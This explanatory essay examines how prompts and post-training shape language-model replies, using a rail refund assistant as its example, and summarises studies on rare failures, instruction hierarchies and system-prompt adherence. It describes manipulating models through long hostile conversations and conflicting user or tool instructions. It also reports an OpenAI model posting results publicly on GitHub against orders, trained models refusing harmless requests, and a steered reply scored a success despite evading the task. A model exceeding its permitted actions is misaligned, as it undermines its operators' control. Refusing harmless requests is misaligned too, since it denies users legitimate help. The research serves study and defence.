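Training might break the second condition. A developer can train a model on conversations in which customers are furious and the assistant stays calm. A hostile sentence would then be almost as likely under the well-behaved part as under the ill-behaved one. If each sentence multiplied the odds by 1.01 instead of 3, it would take 695 of them to push the refund assistant without its system prompt past even odds, and a deployer could prevent that by ending chats after 50 messages. Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit on length can protect a model in theory. The protection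 for a real model depends on how much each sentence shifts the odds.

The researchers could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used a version trained to behave badly as a stand-in for the ill-behaved part. Measured this way, the parts were about five times as distinguishable in the post-trained model as in the base model for both behaviours they tested. Post-training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. They leave this as a conjecture, and measuring two behaviours with a stand-in is not enough to settle it.

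*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by measuring how the probability of answering in keeping with a given personality changed as the conversation supplied more evidence for it. Their formula adds the evidence to the logarithm of the starting odds, as the mixture model does, and also allows for direct changes to the model's internal state. On data not used to fit it, the formula's predictions for Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The probability changed little at first and then shifted rapidly, much as in the table.

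However, each new piece of evidence counted for less than the one before, so assuming a constant factor of three per sentence is too pessimistic. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences, the refund assistant's odds would pass 50:50 at the fortieth hostile sentence without a system prompt and at the 159th with one. The formula also fitted averages better than individual cases. The experiments covered only simple choices between fixed answers, on models with fewer than ten billion weights.

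Other studies give evidence that language models do not do exact Bayesian updating. When the order of a series doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average as it generates more of the series and learns from what it generated. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that language models violate this requirement. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that they also generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a conversation.

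As the mixture model predicts, accumulated text seems able to switch a language model from one kind of behaviour to another, sometimes abruptly. But the mixture model is a poor guide to how many sentences this takes in a particular product. The rail company can't look up the value of $\alpha$ for its own system, and it would be unwise to rely on the figure of thirteen sentences.

### What post-training changes

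Post-training mostly changes how likely each behaviour is, and it seldom makes one impossible. The mathematics of a common method shows why. In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model writes replies, a scoring system rewards the better ones, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from where it started. If this training worked perfectly, the new probability of a reply $y$ would be

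$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{old}}(y\mid c)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential is again always positive. Suppose the starting model would answer a complaint with an insult 4% of the time, and the reward makes insults 10,000 times less likely relative to other replies. The model would still write one about four times in a million.

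Under the same formula, a reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training then has no examples to reinforce, so developers would need something else, such as more data or stronger pretraining. This is consistent with the lasting effect of removing technical knowledge from the data before pretraining.

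Real training departs from the formula in both directions. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), rewards that are frequent and accurate enough can teach a model behaviour that it almost never showed before. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning made some correct answers disappear from a model's range. That work concerned reasoning problems, but presumably insults could disappear in the same way. A deployer would struggle to tell whether an insult had disappeared or had only become extremely rare.

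Post-training greatly narrows the range. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of choices a model has at each step. If the number is 12, the model's next choice is as unpredictable as the roll of a fair 12-sided die. Post-training reduced the number by a factor of two to five across several tasks, and in some cases it fell from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. If it stayed at 1.2 for 100 tokens, the model would have an effective range of about 83 million replies, far fewer than $10^{500}$.

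Much of the narrowing appears to come from the opening words. When Yang and colleagues gave a base model a short opening in the style of an assistant, such as "Sure", its effective number of choices fell sharply too. They suggest that post-training steers a model onto predictable paths already present in the base model. Inserting unexpected text partway through a reply widened the range again, at least for a while. The effective number of choices also leaves out most rare replies, which are the ones that worry a deployer.

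Angell and colleagues looked for those rare replies in five small post-trained models, using 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, the models gave a harmful reply to between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply ranged from 17.9% for the safest model to 99.5% for the least safe. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples but less safe with more than about 1,000 replies per request. Because the requests were for harmful material, these rates don't measure how models answer questions about late trains, but they show that testing a single reply per question can miss many failures.

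### What a clean test proves

Suppose the rail company tries its assistant on 3,000 conversations and finds no objectionable reply. If the true failure rate is $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so a company that sees none can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, or 0.1% here. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 cases.

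To show that a fault occurs less than once in a million replies, the company would need to check about three million replies and find no faults. At one minute per reply, this would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A language model could check the replies instead, but it also makes mistakes. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the three million replies, while a fault that occurs once in a million replies would appear in about three of them.

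The trials must also be representative of what customers will send. Asking the same 300 questions 10,000 times each would produce three million replies but very little information about any other question. As *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, tests can set limits on behaviour only within the conditions they cover. The count also applies only to the system tested, so if the company edits its prompt, the earlier trials no longer strictly apply.

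OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work alone for long periods failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it also posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited use with closer monitoring. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

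Researchers can use importance sampling to estimate the rate of rare harmful replies from fewer trials. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of the model they were testing, so that harmful replies turned up often enough to study, and then corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the real model to write a certain reply, each appearance of that reply counts as one hundredth. The technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain counting, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires access to the model's weights, so a deployer that rents a closed model can't use it.

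Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the riskiest test messages. They estimate the probability that each test message leads to a bad reply, then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast how the maximum rises as the number of messages grows. When they used 900 messages to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast for misuse was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. For a company that has tested 900 messages, this is much more informative than the rule of three. But the method assumes that the test messages and the later ones come from the same source, and the forecast can change depending on which ten messages happen to be riskiest.

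The rarest faults are hard to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as too low to measure by plain sampling. It also notes that an existing method, which searches for inputs that trigger a fault, often finds none when the fault is very rare and so wrongly estimates the rate as zero.

### When a tiny probability matters

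A sceptic could object that an output with a nonzero probability may still be too rare to matter. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this argument about false statements. Earlier work had proved that any language model must give false answers to infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues proved that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the total probability of those inputs can be made as small as one likes, so that users almost never send them.

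The same reasoning applies to softmax. The objectionable replies among the $10^{500}$ possible ones could have a combined probability of one in a trillion, in which case no deployer would need to worry about them. There are too many possible replies for a deployer to check, but their number doesn't show how often the objectionable ones appear.

In practice, how often a fault appears depends on both its rate per reply and the number of replies. A fault that occurs once in a million replies appears about ten times a day in a service that sends ten million replies a day. If the refund assistant sends 2,000 a day, the same fault appears about once in 500 days. The company might tolerate one rude reply in that time, but it would be less willing to tolerate one that sent a passenger onto the track.

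The rate can also change, because it is an average over whatever customers write. A strike that strands thousands of people would suddenly change those messages, and some users deliberately try to make an assistant misbehave. The proof by Suzuki and colleagues covers neither case, since it assumes that later inputs resemble the training data. Training can still improve a model's responses when a conversation turns dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that such training improved safe responses by 50% in the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. OpenAI designed these tests around difficult cases, so the figures don't give a rate for ordinary use.

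A company can learn a lot about the more common faults from tests it can afford. If the assistant quotes the right deadline in all 300 representative conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the rate of wrong deadlines, which could still mean 20 a day. If it makes no mistakes in 3,000 conversations, the limit falls to two a day.

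## How does a system prompt change what the model says?

A system prompt changes the text that the model continues, but not the model itself. When the rail company puts its five rules before a customer's question, the model computes the probability of every token in its reply from both the rules and the question.

### Rules and questions in one sequence

The product's software joins the system prompt and the messages into one sequence, using special tokens to mark where the system prompt, the user's turn and the model's reply each begin. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that these role tokens let a model distinguish the types of message. They mean little to a base model, so post-training has to teach their use. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites earlier comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning, in which much of what the tuning added was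 found at the role tokens and in the system prompt. Some models have no marker for the system prompt. The template for Google's Gemma 3, for example, places that text inside the user's turn.

Suppose the search step fetched a passage saying passengers delayed by an hour or more may claim half their fare within 28 days. The customer asks, "My train was 70 minutes late. What do I get back?" Given the passage but no system prompt, a general assistant might answer, "Under the policy, you will get half your fare back. Your travel insurance might cover the rest, and I can draft a complaint if you like." Given the five rules as well, it might answer, "Under the policy, you can claim half your fare within 28 days. Staff will confirm the amount once they have checked your claim."

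The first reply promises money, strays into insurance and offers to handle a complaint that should go to staff. The two replies first differ at the word after "Under the policy, you". Without rules, the model might give "will" a probability of 70% and "can" 20%. The rule against promising money might change these to 10% and 80%. The model adds the chosen word to the text and continues from there. After "can", "claim" becomes likely, and a deadline would naturally follow.

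No separate program enforces the rules in a system prompt. The software that Gehman and colleagues used to ban words set the probability of each listed word to zero, but an instruction in a prompt can only make a word less likely. In this example, one customer in ten would still read "you will". An output filter might catch that reply, but someone would have to program the rule into it separately.

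### What a large developer's prompt contains

Anthropic publishes the core system prompt of its Claude assistant. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed a new paragraph in the version for Claude Fable 5.1. It begins: "Claude does not provide synthesis, production, or distribution guidance for illegal substances." Earlier versions also covered this subject. The quoted sentence describes Claude in the third person instead of giving it an order, but both forms work by making some continuations more likely than others.

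The published text is only part of what the model receives. In a conversation Willison quotes, Claude listed further blocks that follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. They cover memory, web search and citations, file creation, and when Claude may end a conversation. A model's account of its own prompt isn't proof, but Willison concludes that important parts remain unpublished. Breunig (2026) worked from an extracted copy in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*. He compares versions and argues that prompts have to keep up with constantly changing models and products.

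Longer prompts are not always better. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the company shortened its programming assistant's prompt because its newest models work better with less. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that early models needed short prompts with many examples and strict prohibitions, and that prompts then grew as models understood more. He now finds that examples tend to constrain a model that could have thought of something better. A rail company, however, may well want examples to constrain its refund assistant.

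### From worked examples to written rules

Few-shot prompting means steering a base model with worked examples. To get a translation, a user would write a few sentences with their translations, add an untranslated sentence and let the model continue the pattern.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes using the same idea to make a general assistant. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The team placed this text before the user's question and tested models with 13 million to 52 billion weights.

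The prompt made the models better at choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses, and larger models generally did better. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. In a test with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity rose with model size when the 14 conversations were left out, but appeared to fall with size when they were included. The prompt confused smaller models and made them worse at programming, but it made the two largest models better at it.

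A prompt of 4,600 words takes up space and computing time in every call. Askell and colleagues therefore trained its effect into the weights, a method they called context distillation. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the copy in training, they minimized

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $X$ is ordinary text from a large collection. The original model reads $X$ with the prompt in front of it, the copy reads $X$ alone, and training moves the copy's probabilities towards the original's. The copy ends up behaving as though the prompt were always there.

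Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from putting that text in its context. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes the model assign a higher probability to such lists, but doesn't make it predict that its next text will begin with 64. Similarly, if the rail company fine-tuned a model on its five rules, the model would become more likely to write rules for rail companies, but not necessarily to follow them.

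Context distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, including toxicity. People who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit.

Askell and colleagues doubted that prompts alone would be enough. A prompted model may only imitate some blend of its training data, so it could sound honest while falsely implying that it can book a flight. Similarly, a refund assistant might say it had submitted a claim when it had no way to submit one.

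Instruction tuning then replaced few-shot prompting for most purposes. It trains a model on instructions and good responses to them. A deployer could now write "Promise no money" and expect the model to treat the sentence as an instruction, whereas a base model might continue the text by adding another rule.

### Can a prompt replace post-training?

Some researchers think post-training adds little that a good prompt couldn't. They start from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

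In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had post-trained models answer 1,000 requests and compared each token with the corresponding base model's predictions at that point. In their main comparison, the post-trained model's token was the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and they became less common as the reply went on.

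This somewhat overstates the similarity, because the base model always continued text that the post-trained model had written and never had to start a good answer itself. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal, as in the difference between "You can claim" and "You cannot claim".

Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that gives a base model general rules for an assistant and three carefully styled examples. OpenAI's models graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's own post-trained version. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral 7B also outscored the post-trained version, 4.63 to 4.44, but the smaller Llama 2 7B scored below its post-trained version, 4.33 to 4.47. Lin and colleagues cautioned that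 models may still need tuning for programming, mathematics and use as agents.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models with MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up and another model scores the replies from 1 to 10.

| Model | First reply: URIAL | First reply: post-trained | Second reply: URIAL | Second reply: post-trained |
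|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first replies, URIAL scored higher than post-training only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It scored lower on newer models, and usually much lower on follow-up questions. One reason is that its examples were all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to the examples, Llama 3.1 8B's score on second replies rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the post-trained model's 7.73.

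Part of URIAL's success came from greedy decoding. With the same settings but no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies, compared with 7.00 for URIAL.

The most relevant result for a deployer is that removing the written rules from URIAL made no clear difference to Mistral 7B v0.2, whose first replies improved with each added example. The examples also had to be correct. When the researchers used six examples but gave each question another question's answer, the first-reply score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 7.81 to 2.13. MT-Bench measures the quality of answers, not obedience to rules, so the result from removing the rules doesn't prove that the base model ignored them. But it suggests that a list of rules like the rail company's depends on post-training for much of its effect.

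*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) estimated the length in bits of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score, counting any prompt, training examples or new weights in it. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B from below 30% to 72.2% on school mathematics problems, which supports the hypothesis.

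However, prompts generally brought only modest gains, and the best scores needed far more information. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics. After post-training, using more than 10,000 bits made little difference, though this may be partly because the post-training data included material for the same tests. Still, the result accounts for evidence on both sides, since much of the ability is there after pretraining and post-training lets a short prompt bring it out.

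### Training a model to rank its instructions

A model that follows instructions well will also follow bad ones from a user, so developers train it to prioritize the deployer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this using two kinds of training examples.

The first kind of training teaches the model to follow a user's instruction that fits the system prompt. The researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" between the system prompt and the user's message, then trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. The second kind teaches the model to disregard an instruction that doesn't fit. The model learns to answer as though it had never seen the instruction, or to refuse if it can't proceed otherwise. Under this scheme, the refund assistant should agree to reply in Polish but should not write a history essay, even though no rule mentions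 essays.

Wallace and colleagues used a form of context distillation for narrow tasks such as translation. They gave a model an extra system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as material to work on, collected its good responses, and then trained on them without the extra message.

The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to manipulation by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of manipulation left out of the training data. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests, mainly ones that resembled manipulation or asked about the system prompt. Writing the hierarchy into the system prompt without the training helped far less, although combining the two sometimes worked best.

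Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy more exactly. OpenAI now places its own system message above the deployer's, followed by the user and then tools. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $C_i$ the set of replies that satisfies the instructions at level $i$, counting down from the top. Then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

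If the rail company forbids promises of money and the customer asks for Polish, some replies satisfy both, and the model should choose one of them. If the customer demands a promise of £50, no reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore the demand. Taken literally, the formula would also have the model ignore a request for Polish in the same message. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) instead want the model to reject only the conflicting part and help with the rest.

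Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 Mini on tasks that would be easy if the messages didn't conflict, such as producing output in a fixed format. A short program graded each reply, so GPT-5 Mini couldn't earn rewards by fooling a judge model. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and adapted them to GPT-5 Mini's weaknesses. Some requests only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure.

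The average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 83% to 95% when the deployer's instructions conflicted with the user's, but stayed at 86% when OpenAI's instructions conflicted with the deployer's. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons against OpenAI's older o1, down from 71%.

Zheng and colleagues trained models to reason about which instruction takes precedence before answering. Each of the 7,192 training examples pairs a system prompt with a user's message, and the two conflict in about half of the examples. They also tried adding three sentences to the system prompt that told the model to think about how the system prompt and the user's message relate, and to follow the system prompt if they conflict. The table shows scores on test cases with a conflict.

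| Model | Reasoning alone | With the three sentences | With training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Training improved the three older models more than the prompt did, as Wallace and colleagues also found. For the newest model, a three-sentence prompt produced nearly all of the improvement. That model is also larger, and its developer may already have trained it to rank instructions, so the table can't show which of these differences made the prompt so effective.

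Variety in the training examples also matters. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, noticed that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained conflicts over details but none between whole tasks. They created 9,544 conflicts between whole tasks. In one, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. The correct reply is the user's message, unaltered, inside the tags.

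Customers are unlikely to write anything like this, but the training carried over to realistic tasks. The researchers divided each model's score on a task with a conflict by its score on the same task without one. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Average performance on tasks with no conflict changed by less than two points. The researchers did not test the models against people who adapt their manipulation to the new training.

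### Which instruction wins

Training has not made every model equally likely to follow the system prompt over the user. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in English or in Spanish. When given one instruction at a time, every model complied more than 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across the models.

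To isolate the effect of the system role, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and recorded how often the model followed the first. They subtracted this rate from how often the model followed the system prompt when the two instructions conflicted. A positive difference means the system role gives an instruction extra weight.

| Effect of the system role | Models | Difference |
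|---|---|---|
| Adds weight | Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 E4B | +0.45, +0.20, +0.19 |
| Little effect | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 E2B | +0.02, −0.03 |
| Reduces weight | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.15, −0.26, −0.29 |

Gemma 3 mentioned the contradiction in about a third of its replies but didn't reliably follow the system prompt. A plausible reason is that it has no system marker. The effect grew with model size within the Gemma 4 family, but size alone is clearly not enough to produce it, since Llama 3.3 70B is the largest of the eight models.

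Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt least often, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues examined its internal activity just before it began to reply. A simple classifier predicted from this activity which of the two conflicting instructions the model would follow, with 97% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the instructions and their phrasing reached 80%. The researchers point out that a model that sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere, so the meaningful result is the 17-point gap between the classifiers. Results for Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b were similar.

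They then tried to change the outcome. For each of four conflicts, they found the direction in the model's internal state that separated the two outcomes. Adding the average of these four directions to the model's state as it wrote raised the share of replies that followed the system prompt from 0.132 to 0.530, excluding replies that were broken text. With the direction that best separated the outcomes across the four conflicts, the share reached only 0.156, so a direction that separates the outcomes well does not necessarily work well for changing them.

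The steering was also uneven. Each conflict had two versions, with the instructions swapped between the system prompt and the user. Six of the eight versions rose above 0.65, while two hardly moved. Some replies obeyed the rule at the expense of the content. In one test at a slightly lower strength, the system prompt required the present tense, while the user asked for money-saving tips in the past tense. The steered model replied in the future tense that no tips would be found, and the scoring program counted this as a success.

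The steering result comes from one model and four conflicts, all about format or wording. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on rules about meaning, such as "Promise no money."

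## How reliably do models keep to their system prompts?

The best current models follow their system prompts in nearly every test where nobody asks them to break a rule, and in most tests where somebody does. Weaker models do much worse, and scores fall with more rules and longer conversations. Nothing forces a model to follow its prompt, so a deployer has to measure how well the prompt works.

### A game with twenty rules

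Mu and colleagues built a simple test from a real assistant in the GPT Store, a text adventure about pirates in Amsterdam. They added between 1 and 20 rules to its system prompt, each requiring the model to use certain words under a certain condition, and then sent messages that triggered the rules one after another. None of the messages conflicted with the rules or was designed to trick the model. A model passed only if it responded correctly to every rule. The five models, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, did fairly well with a few rules, but every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number grew.

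The test is strict, because one slip fails the whole conversation. If a model keeps each rule with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, it keeps all $k$ rules with probability

$$P(\text{all kept})=p^k$$

A model that follows each rule 98% of the time therefore follows all five of the refund assistant's rules in 90% of replies, and would follow all twenty rules in 67% if there were twenty. The last column below shows the formula's results for the assistant's 2,000 replies a day.

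| Each rule kept | All 5 kept | All 20 kept | Replies a day that break one of 5 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 819 |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 192 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 98 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 10 |

So a pass rate near zero with twenty rules is compatible with a model that keeps most of them most of the time.

Real failures are not independent. At 98% per rule, a model would keep all twenty rules in 98% of replies if it broke them all in the same replies, and in 60% if it never broke two in the same reply. The table also assumes that every rule applies to every reply. The rail company's rule about handing complaints to staff can fail only when a customer complains, so the true number of bad replies would be lower.

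The value of $p$ also varies between rules. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 15 types of instruction, one at a time. The model always complied when told to add a title or avoid commas, but it hit a specific character count only 62% of the time and the right number of sentences 73% of the time. By the formula, GPT-4o would follow five of the easiest types together in about 95% of replies, and the five hardest in about 28%.

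### Rules that get in each other's way

Models also follow some rules less reliably when the rules are combined. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between 1 and 20 instructions, drawn at random from a pool of 22, and measured the share that each model followed. When given one instruction, the models followed it about 96% of the time. When given twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

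These figures exaggerate the problem because some of the instructions were incompatible. A reply can't have both at most 50 words and at least 150, and a reply in JSON, a strict data format, can't also have the headings that other instructions required. Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 were incompatible. A random set of twenty instructions contains about twelve of those pairs on average, so even a perfect model would have scored well below 100%.

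Among the 216 pairs of instructions that a model could satisfy, about 12% failed together significantly more often than their separate failure rates predicted. Sonnet 4.6 never produced a reply with both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, although the two requirements are compatible.

Anand and Chattaraj also had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions once, grouping related ones and stating which should take priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 instructions, the share obeyed rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and by 3 for Gemini, but didn't clearly change for Sonnet itself. A deployer can do the same rewriting by hand. The rail company's prompt has such a conflict, since the published policy may say that passengers "will receive" half their fare, and the assistant can't quote that without seeming to promise money.

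### RealGuardrails

For a more realistic test, called RealGuardrails, Mu and colleagues adapted 14 system prompts from real assistants and added to each a rule to stay on task. They wrote 239 messages by hand, some that fit the prompt and some that plainly conflict with it. About half of these cases also include a list of banned words. Another 504 cases add 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task (translation or role-play) to the conversation to distract the model. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134.

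| Model | Handwritten cases | Cases with distractions |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.4% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% |

In early 2025, GPT-4o broke a rule in about a third of the handwritten cases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were better at ignoring the distractions. This was true even of DeepSeek R1, which did worst on the handwritten cases. R1's template puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without any marker, and Mu and colleagues conclude that the model's developer did not treat following system prompts as a priority.

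They then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B, partly by training it further. They collected 1,850 real system prompts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about ten user messages for each, half of them in conflict with the prompt. One prompt casts the model as Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who may only quack and waddle, and in one of the conflicting messages the user asks for his views on geopolitics. The researchers used GPT-4o's answers as sample replies to train the model on. To train it on preferences, they paired about 10,000 of these answers with worse ones from a weaker model. Both kinds of training also used other public data.

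They also tested methods that leave the weights alone. In double-checking, the model gets its own draft back with an instruction to edit it to fit the system prompt better. Classifier-free guidance computes each token's probability twice, with the system prompt $s$ and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(v)=\log P(v\mid c)+\gamma\,\big[\log P(v\mid s,c)-\log P(v\mid c)\big]+\text{constant}$$

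Here $c$ is the conversation, and $\gamma=1$ gives the model's normal behaviour. In the earlier example, the rule against promising money lowered the probability of "you will" from 70% to 10% and raised that of "you can" from 20% to 80%. With $\gamma=1.5$, "you will" would fall further to about 2% and "you can" would rise to 92%.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Handwritten cases | Cases with distractions |
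|---|---|---|
| As released by Meta | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| Double-checking | 51.5% | 69.8% |
| Guidance | 57.7% | 78.8% |
| Training on sample replies | 50.6% | 29.2% |
| Training on preferences | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Both kinds of training | 66.9% | 81.0% |
| Both kinds of training, and guidance | 68.2% | 83.9% |

Training the model only on good replies barely helped with the handwritten cases and made it much easier to distract. The large gains came from preference training, which shows the model good and bad replies side by side. Preference training alone looks best here, but it left the model easier to manipulate in a separate test, and also training on the good replies fixed that. With both kinds of training, this small model beat GPT-4o mini on every test of system prompts that Mu and colleagues ran.

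Guidance was the most effective of the methods that need no training, but it roughly doubles the computation and requires control over how the software draws tokens. A rail company renting a closed model would normally have neither that control nor the option of training on preferences, so choosing a better model matters more for it than any of these techniques.

### Conflicts in 2026

Newer models do much better. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 cases, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. In 499 cases, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In another 1,824, text returned by a tool conflicts with what the user wants. The remaining 365 are controls with no conflict.

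Models averaged 96.6% on the controls for system prompts, and GPT-5.4 at its medium reasoning setting scored 99.5%. The average fell to 84.6% when the user conflicted with the system prompt and to 69.6% when tool text conflicted with the user. A model's overall score is the mean of its results on these two kinds of conflict.

| Model | User against system prompt | Tool text against user | Overall |
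|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 94.0% | 81.2% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% | 76.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 32.9% |

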